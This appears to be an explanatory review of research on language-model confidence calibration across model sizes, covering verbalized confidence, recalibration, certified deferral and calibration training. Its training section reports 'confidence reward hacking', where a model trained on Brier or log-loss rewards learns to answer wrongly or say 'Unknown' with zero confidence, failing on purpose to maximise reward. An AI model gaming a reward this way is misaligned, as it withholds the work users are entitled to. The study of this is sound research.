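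Whether calibration improves with model size also depends on the confidence measure. The best-calibrated measure averaged confidence over five wordings of each statement. With it, the Llama models' calibration error was 0.036 at 1 billion parameters and 0.048 at 8 billion, so the small model was as well calibrated as the large one. OPT and Qwen3.5 still improved with size. A measure based on the spread of answers across the five wordings mostly got worse with size, and its error in the Gemma 3 family rose from 0.128 to 0.436.

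BEAR is a poor guide to how models handle rare facts, because it covers information chosen to be common enough to appear in training text beyond Wikipedia. It also always lists the right answer among the options, whereas a model asked an open question about an obscure person may never produce it.

### Changed wording

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested whether confidence stays the same when only the prompt's wording changes, and whether it changes when the answer does. They evaluated ten confidence measures on 11 models, whose known sizes range from 7 to 123 billion parameters, using open questions from four datasets.

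One study rewrote the instructions in ten ways, kept the replies that meant the same as the original reply, and measured how much the confidence varied. To test how a different answer affected confidence, it sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and compared confidence between the groups.

Most measures changed little with the wording of the instructions, but individual results could be erratic. Qwen 2.5 14B correctly answered "the anode" to a question about oxidation under all ten instructions, yet its P(True) was 1.00 five times and 0.00 five times. Even a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, when asked which lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, gave P(True) of 0.32 to the wrong answer, "Convex", and 0.00 to the right one, "Concave lens".

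Stability and sensitivity improved slightly with model size, but the trend differed between model families and confidence measures. Larger models mostly did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC, though by less than earlier studies had reported. The researchers note that those studies often looked at only one kind of confidence measure, such as answer likelihood. The smallest models they tested had 7 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about models with 1 to 3 billion.

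More accurate models did not have noticeably better confidence estimates. Across models and measures, accuracy had rank correlations of −0.07 with ECE, −0.17 with the Brier score and −0.16 with AUROC. Lower ECE and Brier scores are better, so the first two correlations are in the expected direction, but the third means that more accurate models tended to separate right answers from wrong ones slightly less well.

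### A 3-billion-parameter model and GPT-4.1

Kapikiran and colleagues studied discrimination directly in September 2026, comparing five models using nine confidence measures. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, 1,531 from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and 1,000 medical entrance exam questions from MedMCQA. The table gives each model's best accuracy and best AUROC across the nine measures.

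| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA AUROC | MMLU accuracy | MMLU AUROC | MedMCQA accuracy | MedMCQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 0.71 | 64% | 0.62 | 45% | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 64% | 0.69 | 65% | 0.65 | 44% | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 62% | 0.73 | 52% | 0.69 | 32% | 0.69 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 51% | 0.73 | 42% | 0.70 | 21% | 0.70 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 40% | 0.62 | 36% | 0.72 | 22% | 0.74 |

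Ministral, with 3 billion parameters, is about half as accurate as GPT-4.1, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than GPT-4.1's does on MMLU and MedMCQA. It does so worse on TruthfulQA. On MMLU, the AUROC rises with each row down the table.

Picking the best of nine measures for each model inflates every AUROC in the table, because some measures will do well by luck. That doesn't explain Ministral's lead on MMLU, where it beat GPT-4.1 on all nine measures, with an average AUROC of 0.66 against 0.58. Ministral won on seven of the nine measures on MedMCQA and four on TruthfulQA. By a standard formula, each AUROC in the table has a standard error of about two points. The differences of 9 to 10 points on MMLU and TruthfulQA are too large to be chance. The 7-point difference on MedMCQA is less secure because the researchers chose from nine measures.

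It is less clear that size caused the differences. The researchers chose models from different families, so any model's score could reflect its developer's methods rather than its size. P(True) gave gpt-oss 120B an AUROC of almost exactly 0.5 on all three datasets, although the model's answer likelihood reached 0.74 on MedMCQA, the highest score in the study. The P(True) prompt may not have suited that model. gpt-oss 120B also graded every model's answers, including its own.

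MMLU and MedMCQA are multiple-choice tests, but the prompt contained only the question. A question that begins "Which of the following" makes little sense without its options, so some of the wrong answers may be due to the missing options. Kadavath and colleagues also found that a small model's answers are easier to sort into right and wrong, which could raise Ministral's AUROC even if it judges answers no better than GPT-4.1.

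Most AUROCs in the study lie between 0.5 and 0.75, which is too low to make a weak model reliable. Suppose the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and each model answers only above a cut-off that keeps half of its right answers. On the 1,000 MedMCQA questions, Ministral would answer about 246 and get 38% of those right. GPT-4.1 has a lower AUROC but would answer about 372 and get 61% right. To match 61%, Ministral could answer only about 3 in every 100 questions.

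### Calibration and discrimination as separate results

The Calibration-AUC that Kapikiran and colleagues report is the AUROC, which measures how well a model's confidence scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Their results therefore don't support their conclusion that calibration stays stable across model sizes.

This removes much of the apparent conflict with Kissling and colleagues. Small models can be far more overconfident than large ones and still rank their answers by confidence equally well, in which case recalibration could fix their scores.

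Studies still disagree about how discrimination changes with model size. Kadavath and colleagues found that it improved with size within one series of models, at least when they tested P(IK) on new kinds of questions. Xia and colleagues found a weak negative relationship between discrimination and accuracy, and Kapikiran and colleagues found no consistent trend with size. Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 comparison controls for training much better than the newer studies do, but its models are old and had no post-training. The newer studies test models that people use, but can't separate the effect of size from that of the models' other differences.

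### Popular and obscure subjects

None of these studies was designed to compare confidence on popular and obscure subjects at several model sizes. BEAR avoids rare entities, Wang and colleagues kept only subjects whose Wikipedia articles get many views, and Kapikiran and colleagues chose datasets by how specialised their topics are. Abdallah and colleagues sorted by page views and found that confidence barely changed, but they averaged their figures over 22 models.

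The closest evidence is from Xia and colleagues, whose tests included PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects, and SciQ, a set of science questions. Their models did best on SciQ and worst on PopQA, where accuracy was almost 50 points lower. The table gives their results for three measures, averaged over models.

| Measure | ECE, SciQ | ECE, PopQA | AUROC, SciQ | AUROC, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
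| Answer likelihood | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| P(True) | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| P(IK) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

On PopQA, answer likelihood and P(True) are much worse calibrated than on SciQ but much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both are almost certainly overconfident on PopQA, since accuracy is so low. P(IK) stays well calibrated, but here it comes from a small classifier trained on questions from the same datasets, so the classifier had already learned how often the models fail on PopQA.

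P(IK) is also computed without the model's answer, so its AUROC of 0.82 on PopQA comes entirely from separating easy questions from hard ones. P(True), which is computed with the answer, scores no higher. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a score that depended only on each question's difficulty reached an AUROC of 0.83 and a calibration error of 0.01, although it gave right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence.

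PopQA mixes famous subjects with obscure ones, so a model can get a high AUROC just by being less confident about unfamiliar names. That clue would mostly disappear if the questions covered only obscure subjects, and the AUROC would probably be lower. To find out whether it drops more for small models than for large ones, researchers would have to group PopQA questions by the subject's page views and compute the AUROC within each group for several sizes of one model family.

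## Confidence stated in words and what recalibration can repair

Most chatbot users can't see the model's token probabilities, but anyone can ask it to state its confidence in an answer as a percentage. This percentage is the model's verbalized confidence. The model writes it as ordinary text, so it need not match the answer's token probabilities.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested whether a small model's stated confidence can be used to decide when it should answer and when it should pass the question to a person. The August 2026 study covers eleven open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, giving a letter and a whole number for its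 confidence. This produced 25,168 predictions. Shen set aside 200 questions from each test to fit corrections and measured the results on the remaining 1,271 ARC-Challenge and 617 TruthfulQA questions.

In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen started from, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose A would have scored 100%. After Shen shuffled the options, always choosing A scored 24.8%.

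### The same high confidence at every size

The table shows the smallest and largest model of each family. Average confidence is accuracy plus raw ECE, which assumes that a model is overconfident at every level. The last three columns give the ECE after each of two kinds of correction, and the AUROC.

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Average confidence | Raw ECE | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, Platt scaling | AUROC |
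|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | ARC | 33.7% | 83% | 0.497 | 0.168 | 0.022 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 86% | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | ARC | 91.8% | 94% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.655 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 91% | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.629 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | ARC | 26.4% | 81% | 0.546 | 0.240 | 0.070 | 0.531 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | TruthfulQA | 24.8% | 79% | 0.539 | 0.254 | 0.073 | 0.503 |
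| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC | 75.8% | 92% | 0.164 | 0.114 | 0.027 | 0.538 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 50.7% | 91% | 0.401 | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.519 |
| Gemma 3 1B | ARC | 25.5% | 94% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Gemma 3 1B | TruthfulQA | 23.7% | 91% | 0.675 | 0.278 | 0.088 | 0.489 |
| Gemma 3 12B | ARC | 89.2% | 96% | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.509 |
| Gemma 3 12B | TruthfulQA | 67.1% | 93% | 0.262 | 0.066 | 0.085 | 0.640 |

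Between the 1B and 12B Gemma models, accuracy on ARC rose from 26% to 89% while average confidence rose from about 94% to 96%. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests. Shen concludes that calibration improves with size because accuracy rises towards a fixed level of confidence, not because larger models express less confidence. In the Llama family, average confidence even rose with size.

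Raw ECE in this study mostly reflects how hard the questions are. Gemma 3 12B has an ECE of 0.068 on ARC and 0.262 on TruthfulQA, although it states about the same confidence on both. On obscure facts, where a small model may get one question in ten right, stating that same confidence would produce an ECE of about 0.8.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Recalibration replaces each stated confidence *c* with a corrected figure *ĉ*, using a rule fitted on questions with known answers. Two common rules work on the logit of the confidence:

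$$\mathrm{logit}(c)=\ln\frac{c}{1-c},\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns a logit back into a probability. The logit is 0 for a confidence of 50%, 2.94 for 95% and −2.94 for 5%. Temperature scaling divides the logit by a single positive number *T*, chosen here to minimise ECE on the calibration questions:

$$\hat c=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{logit}(c)}{T}\right)$$

A *T* above 1 moves every stated confidence towards 50%. A stated 95% becomes 81% with *T* = 2, 57% with *T* = 10 and 50.7% with *T* = 100. A confidence above 50% never falls below 50%, because dividing a positive logit by a positive number leaves it positive.

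This is fatal when a model states more than 50% on every question and is right less than half the time. ECE adds up the gaps in the bins without letting overconfidence in one bin cancel underconfidence in another, so it is at least as large as the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy. Average confidence stays above one half, which gives

$$\mathrm{ECE}\;\ge\;\text{average }\hat c-\text{accuracy}\;>\;\tfrac12-\text{accuracy}$$

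Qwen2.5 0.5B answers 22.4% of TruthfulQA questions correctly. Temperature scaling can lower a stated confidence above 50% toward 50% but not past it, so the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) it can reach for this model is 0.5 − 0.224 = 0.276. The measured ECE after scaling was 0.283. Shen's search stopped at *T* = 100, which reduces a stated 95% to 50.7%, and 0.507 − 0.224 = 0.283.

*T* reached that limit in eight of the 22 combinations of model and test. Shen reports that all eight came within one percentage point of the floor, but by the published figures only five did, and the other three were 1.5 to 3 points above it.

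Platt scaling has a second adjustable number, *b*, that shifts every logit by the same amount:

$$\hat c=\sigma\bigl(a\,\mathrm{logit}(c)+b\bigr)$$

With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −2.7, for example, a stated 95% becomes 23% and a stated 80% becomes 12%. On ARC, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Gemma 3 1B from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. But the model gets only 25.5% of the questions right, about the same as random guessing, and its AUROC is 0.516. The corrected confidence is probably close to 25% for nearly every answer, so it accurately shows that the model is guessing but is little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

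Platt scaling had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in 15 of the 22 combinations and a slightly higher ECE in six. Qwen2.5 14B was already well calibrated on ARC, and Platt scaling made it slightly worse, so Shen's statement that Platt scaling improved every combination is wrong. It helps most where overconfidence is severe. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also reports that Platt scaling outperformed temperature scaling and two other standard methods.

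One of those methods, isotonic regression, fits the best non-decreasing step function. Shen found its ECE similar to Platt scaling's, but it merged an average of 20 distinct confidence levels into five, and sometimes into one. Small models start with few distinct levels because they tend to state round numbers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 91.4% of the figures stated by chat models without reasoning were multiples of 5%.

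### Why the ranking stays the same

Temperature scaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, and so does Platt scaling as long as *a* is positive, as it was in all 22 combinations. AUROC depends only on this order, so it doesn't change. Any cut-off on the new scale selects the same answers as some cut-off on the old scale, so recalibration offers no new trade-off between coverage and risk.

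What changes is the meaning of the figure. After recalibration, a user can choose a cut-off by deciding how many errors are tolerable.

Gemma 3 12B shows why that may not be enough. It answers 89.2% of ARC questions correctly, but its AUROC of 0.509 is indistinguishable from chance, given only about 137 wrong answers in the test. Discarding the less confident half of its answers would leave the error rate near 11%. Its raw ECE of 0.068 looks good only because the model states about 96% confidence almost regardless of the question and is usually right.

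Stated confidence generally separated correct from incorrect answers better in larger Qwen models, though not at every step up in size, while size made little difference in the Llama family. The highest AUROC in the study was 0.655. P(True) and the related scores that Kapikiran and colleagues tested reached 0.74 at best with a 3-billion-parameter model, though on different questions.

### Certifying that a model may answer alone

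Suppose an operator accepts a risk of 20%, meaning that at most one in five of the answers a model gives may be wrong. Shen requires a margin of safety in choosing the cut-off, because the lowest one that keeps errors under 20% on the 200 calibration questions may have done so by luck.

Let *n* be the number of calibration questions above a cut-off and *k* the number of those that the model got wrong. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit *U* is the error rate at which *k* or fewer mistakes would happen with a probability of only δ:

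$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}U^{i}(1-U)^{n-i}=\delta$$

If the true error rate were higher than *U*, a result this good would be even less likely. Shen set δ to 0.05 and divided it by the number of cut-offs tried, because each extra cut-off is another chance of a good result by luck. The procedure then chooses the lowest cut-off whose *U* is within the accepted risk. If no cut-off qualifies, the model passes every question to a person.

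The margin is large with so few questions. With 20 cut-offs, a model that answers all 200 calibration questions can make at most 24 mistakes (12%) under a 20% limit and at most 8 (4%) under a 10% limit.

At a 20% limit, three of the 22 combinations received a certificate:

- Qwen2.5 14B on ARC answered 99.8% of the test questions, and 8.1% of those answers were wrong.
- Qwen2.5 7B on ARC answered 93.3%, with 10.8% wrong.
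- Qwen2.5 14B on TruthfulQA answered 43.6%, with 14.2% wrong.

Stated confidence contributed little to the two ARC certificates, since both models could have answered every question and kept their error rates well under 20%. On TruthfulQA, the 14B model was wrong on 21.5% of all questions, so the cut-off, equivalent to a corrected confidence of 0.702, was useful. For example, the model stated 90% confidence in a wrong answer to a legal question about domestic violence. Platt scaling lowered this to 69.6%, below the cut-off, so the question went to a person.

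No combination received a certificate at a 10% limit. The best one got 8.1% of its test answers wrong, so it would be expected to make about 16 mistakes in 200 calibration questions, twice as many as are allowed. Certifying that error rate at the 10% limit would take roughly 2,000 calibration questions. Gemma 3 12B got no certificate for ARC even at 20%, although it was more accurate on the test questions than Qwen2.5 7B. Shen doesn't publish the calibration error counts, but a few unlucky mistakes among the 200 questions could explain this.

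### When the guarantee lapses

The certificate applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the calibration questions. Shen reused ARC cut-offs on TruthfulQA for five models, and all five exceeded the 20% error limit. Llama 3.1 8B answered 95.9% of the questions, and about half of its answers were wrong. Fitting a separate temperature for each test reduced Gemma 3 12B's excess over the limit from 12.6 points to 0.9. Llama stayed about 30 points over because its confidence is barely higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

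An operator who calibrates a model on general trivia and then lets people ask about obscure villages would face the same problem. Shen did not test rare entities, and both tests include the right answer among the options. The study therefore gives no direct evidence about a model that must recall an unfamiliar name from memory.

All eleven models also ran in quantized builds, which store parameters at reduced precision. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a related guarantee on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models at three precisions. With each version calibrated separately, risk stayed below the 10% limit at every precision, but the share of questions answered was more sensitive to precision. Operators should therefore calibrate the exact build they will run.

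Shen checked whether the prompt was the cause by rewording it for three of the models on TruthfulQA. Accuracy changed by at most four points, and the median stated confidence stayed at 90% to 95%.

### Open questions about obscure facts

Multiple-choice questions make small models look better than they are. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with and without answer options. Asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, one model answered Geoffrey Hinton with 93% confidence, but the winner was Michio Sugeno.

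| Model | Right, open question | ECE, open question | Right, four options | ECE, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 0.450 | 73.4% | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 0.750 | 47.4% | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 0.799 | 44.6% | 0.367 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5% | 0.799 | 45.6% | 0.367 |

Accuracy and ECE on the open questions add up to 80–86% for each of the four models. GPT-4o is better calibrated than the small models because it answers more questions correctly, as we would expect from Shen's account, but it is still badly overconfident.

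In a preregistered study, *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave 524 open trivia questions to seven models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the models stated at least 95% confidence in 91.7% of their replies. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never stated confidence below 50%. AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, but a confidence cut-off can separate only the few replies whose stated confidence differs from the rest. Cacioli argues that rescaling cannot recover information missing from the stated confidence.

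The information may still exist inside the model. When Cacioli averaged the confidence of all seven models on each question, the average had a correlation of 0.50 with the question's difficulty. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models encode well-calibrated information about their accuracy, in a direction almost unrelated to the one that controls stated confidence.

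Cacioli's study used one short prompt and always took the most likely reply. A second prompt, with ten verbal categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain", pushed accuracy below 5% in five of the seven models. That prompt told the models to rate "the answer above" before they had given one, so the result is weak evidence about verbal scales in general. Tao (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared 80 models on difficult exam questions and found that uncertainty expressed in ordinary language was better calibrated than a stated number and better at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

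#### Stated confidence on PopQA

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test on rare facts. Models answered PopQA questions and then, in a separate step, gave their confidence from 0 to 99. The ECE was 0.492 for Qwen2.5 3B and 0.647 for Qwen2.5 7B. The larger model was also worse on NQOpen, a set of real Google queries (0.626 against 0.551). This is the opposite of Shen's trend, and of *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), where calibration improved from the 3B to the 72B model of the same family. The larger model presumably knows more, so its confidence must have risen faster than its accuracy. Two sizes of one family can't establish a trend, but they show that calibration on open questions doesn't always improve with size.

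The floor on temperature scaling also appears in these results. For Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 0.568 to 0.302, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.008. A floor of about 0.30 implies that the model answered roughly 20% of the questions correctly. On MMLU, where the same model does much better, the two methods worked about equally well.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for the source of the high confidence figures. They studied cases in which Qwen2.5 3B had given a confident wrong answer and its confidence fell when they replaced that answer with the correct one. For instance, the model had called the politician Henry Feilden an architect. Replacing "architect" with "politician" lowered the model's preference for high figures, but the wrong answer "priest" and the absurd "board game" lowered it almost as much. In these cases, confidence depended on whether the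 answer was the model's own, and hardly at all on whether it was true.

The researchers then replaced the output of ten influential components in Llama 3.2 3B with a fixed average. ECE on PopQA fell from 0.570 to 0.018, and the Brier score fell to 0.161. A constant guess of 20% would score about 0.160, so this edit seems to have made confidence uniformly low without making it informative. A gentler edit subtracted part of the signal instead of overwriting it, and reached a lower Brier score of 0.146 but a higher ECE of 0.063.

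Newer small models also rarely state low confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies to mathematics questions (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*). Worked examples in the prompt don't reliably help either. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the stated confidence of OLMo 3 7B on trivia had a Brier score of 0.272, where lower is better, compared with 0.275 for random numbers. Adding three examples raised the model's score to 0.280.

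#### Adding information instead of rescaling

Improving the ranking takes more information than a single stated confidence. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, get this information by asking the model about rival answers. If a model says it is 60% confident that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and 60% confident that he was born in 1990, the two figures can't both be right. When the total confidence across incompatible answers exceeds 100%, their method divides the confidence in the chosen answer by that total, so 60% becomes 50% here and falls further with each additional year the model finds plausible.

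Unlike Platt scaling, this correction can change how answers rank by confidence, because two answers with the same initial confidence may have different rivals. In a test on Qwen3 8B with P(True) as the confidence score, the total confidence in rival answers was usually higher on questions the model got wrong. The correction needs this pattern to improve the ranking.

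## Whether a small model is easier or harder to train into calibration

Rescaling corrects a model's reported confidence without changing the model. Further training can change the model, and OpenAI has argued that small models may have an advantage here. In the September 2025 post announcing their paper, Kalai and colleagues dispute the belief that only large models are capable enough to avoid hallucination. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can answer a question in Māori with "I don't know", whereas a model that knows some Māori has to work out how confident to be. They add that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

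### No knowledge and partial knowledge

The point about computation is right for calibration in the strict sense. Platt scaling, which adjusts only two numbers, removed most of the calibration error of Shen's smallest models, but it didn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

The Māori example avoids this difficulty because the model only has to recognise the language. A question about an obscure village has the same form as one about Paris, and a small model can answer some of each kind. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) tested several small open-weight models on 500 PopQA questions each, with three worked examples in the prompt. Qwen3 0.6B answered 11.4% correctly, Qwen3 8B 21.4% and Llama 3.1 8B 28.0%.

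A model that knows a share *a* of the answers has to sort the questions it can answer from the rest. The uncertainty that it has to remove, in bits per question, is

$$H(a)=-a\log_2 a-(1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

This is 0 for a model that can recall none of the facts or all of them, and it peaks at 1 for a model that can recall half. It is 0.51 for Qwen3 0.6B and 0.86 for Llama 3.1 8B. As Kalai and colleagues' argument implies, the smaller model has less to learn about which facts it can recall, but its value is still about half the maximum.

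The smaller model also has less to gain from learning which questions it can answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention earns nothing. Over 100 questions, Qwen3 0.6B would score about −77 by always answering, 0 by always abstaining and 11 by answering only what it knows. Llama 3.1 8B would score about −44, 0 and 28. Qwen3 0.6B could therefore get most of its possible improvement by always abstaining, which would prevent overconfidence but make the model useless.

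Training can change how often a small-tier model guesses. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models of unpublished size on SimpleQA. The mini version of GPT-5 with reasoning got 22% right, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The two models know about the same amount, but their guess rates, the share of questions they answered wrongly out of those they didn't get right, are 33% and 99%. The comparison includes no larger model, so it doesn't show that the change was easier to make in a small one.

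### Training on graded answers

One way to train confidence directly is to fine-tune a model on answers that a grader has marked right or wrong. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) does this, and Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) similarly. The target is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Since the model can't predict every outcome, it minimizes its loss by matching its confidence to its success rate on questions it can't tell apart. If it can't distinguish the birthdays it has stored from those it hasn't, its confidence settles at its average accuracy on birthdays.

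Later work has turned to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer and a confidence and receives a reward for the pair. The choice of reward matters a great deal. If the reward is the negative of the Brier score, a right answer at confidence *c* gets −(1 − *c*)² and a wrong one gets −*c*². A model with a chance *p* of being right does best by reporting *c* = *p*, which gives an expected reward of −*p*(1 − *p*), or −0.21 at *p* = 30%. But the model can get 0, the highest possible reward, by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

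The Māori argument also points to a problem in training. A model is easiest to calibrate when it knows nothing, so a reward for calibration alone can push a model into acting ignorant. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They found that to avoid it, honest confidence must earn the highest reward at every value of *p*, and that reward must rise with *p*, so that the model always gains by trying to answer correctly.

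The table gives six of the rewards they tested. The last two columns are calculated from the reward formulas and assume honest confidence. Giving up scores 0 under all six, so a negative figure means that giving up scores higher than trying.

| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | Expected reward | At *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | *p* | 0.20 |
| Log loss | ln *c* | ln(1 − *c*) | *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) | −0.50 |
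| Brier score | −(1 − *c*)² | −*c*² | −*p*(1 − *p*) | −0.16 |
| Brier-2 | 1 − 2(1 − *c*)² | −2*c*² | *p*(2*p* − 1) | −0.12 |
| Brier-1 | 1 − (1 − *c*)² | −*c*² | *p*² | 0.04 |
| Brier-log hybrid | *c* | *c* + ln(1 − *c*) | *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) | 0.02 |

Brier-2 rewards correct answers but weights calibration too heavily, so a model scores higher by giving up on any question it has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. A small model's chance is below 50% on most questions about rare facts.

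#### What the rewards did to a 3-billion-parameter model

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B with each reward on mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, a set of questions with source texts. They also made a harder version of HotpotQA by randomly removing two of the sources. This version is the closest of their tests to factual recall, because the model has to rely on its stored knowledge when a relevant source is missing. The table shows accuracy after training.

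| Reward | Altered HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Brier score | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier-2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Brier-1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 33.1% |

Accuracy collapsed on every dataset when the model was trained with the plain Brier score or log loss. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Under Brier-2, it lost 16% of its right answers on the easy HotpotQA questions and 54% on the hard ones, as expected if it stopped trying to answer the questions it was least likely to get right.

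Brier-1 kept accuracy close to the level that the correctness reward achieved. The researchers report the same of their other safe rewards, but in their own figures the model lost between 30% and 43% of its right answers on DeepMath under the Brier-log hybrid. In theory, the hybrid gives the model no reason to fail on purpose. A possible cause is that it gives very little reward for trying when the model is usually wrong. At *p* = 10%, the expected reward for an honest attempt is 0.01 under Brier-1 and 0.005 under the hybrid, compared with 0.1 for correctness alone. Training on obscure facts would put a small model at similarly low values of *p*.

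Training on correctness alone left the model the most overconfident, while the Brier-1 and hybrid rewards left it well calibrated on BigMath, another set of mathematics problems. Results for Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B mostly followed the same order. All three models are small, so the study can't show whether a large model would have been harder to train.

#### Averaging over many quizzes

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to a grading rule from Kalai and colleagues. Take a quiz in which a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*t*/(1 − *t*). Answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*. A model that states confidence *c* should therefore answer on every quiz whose threshold is below *c* and abstain on the others. Averaging its score over all thresholds, with weights *w*(*t*), gives

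$$f(c)=\int_0^c w(t)\,dt,\qquad g(c)=-\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

where *f* is the reward for a right answer and *g* the reward for a wrong one. Equal weights produce the Brier-log hybrid, and *w*(*t*) = 2(1 − *t*), which gives more weight to lenient quizzes, produces Brier-1. Tan and colleagues proved that no choice of non-negative weights gives the model a reason to fail on purpose.

The formula doesn't determine whether a model that doesn't know the answer should guess with near-zero confidence or say that it lacks the information. Ternary rewards address that choice directly by giving abstention a separate reward.

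### A 4-billion-parameter model against frontier models

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares models trained with rewards of this general kind against frontier models. Behavioural calibration means a model's decision to answer or abstain tracks the risk threshold it is given. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3, including one with 4 billion parameters, and tested two sources of confidence: the figure the model wrote and the critic value, which is the reward that part of the training system expects an answer to earn.

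As the threshold rose, the hallucination rate fell faster for the trained models than for the frontier models or for Qwen3 trained with a standard correctness reward. Their accuracy matched that of the correctness-trained Qwen3. The trained models came close to behavioural calibration, whereas the frontier models responded less consistently to the threshold.

A model's hallucination rate falls whenever it abstains more, and the paper attributes the reduction to abstention. The trained models weren't simply refusing every question, because their accuracy stayed level with that of the same small model trained under a different reward. That check doesn't cover the frontier models, though. The result is good evidence that a 4-billion-parameter model can learn to act on its confidence, but it doesn't show that the model separates its right answers from its wrong ones better than a frontier model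 does. The frontier models presumably had no training on this target.

### Wrong answers despite some probability on the right one

The other half of the Māori argument is that partial knowledge makes confidence harder to judge. If so, larger models should have calibration problems of their own. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) claim to have found such a problem in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*. They tested nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 3,000 short questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, two general trivia sets.

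For each question, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. They call a wrong answer a commitment failure if this total was at least 0.2. In one example, the right answer was St Basil's Cathedral. The tokens "Saint", "St" and "C" totaled about 0.5, but "Mos", which begins a different answer, had 0.31, more than any one of them.

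The table gives the smallest and largest models of each family and one in between. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Model | Accuracy | Commitment failures, share of wrong answers | Wrong first token despite 0.2 on the right one, share of wrong answers | The same, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 8.3% | 16% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29.4% | 32% | 6.0% | 4.3% |
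| Qwen2.5 72B | 36.4% | 41% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.8% | 16% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.8% | 33% | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.7% | 47% | 10.2% | 5.7% |

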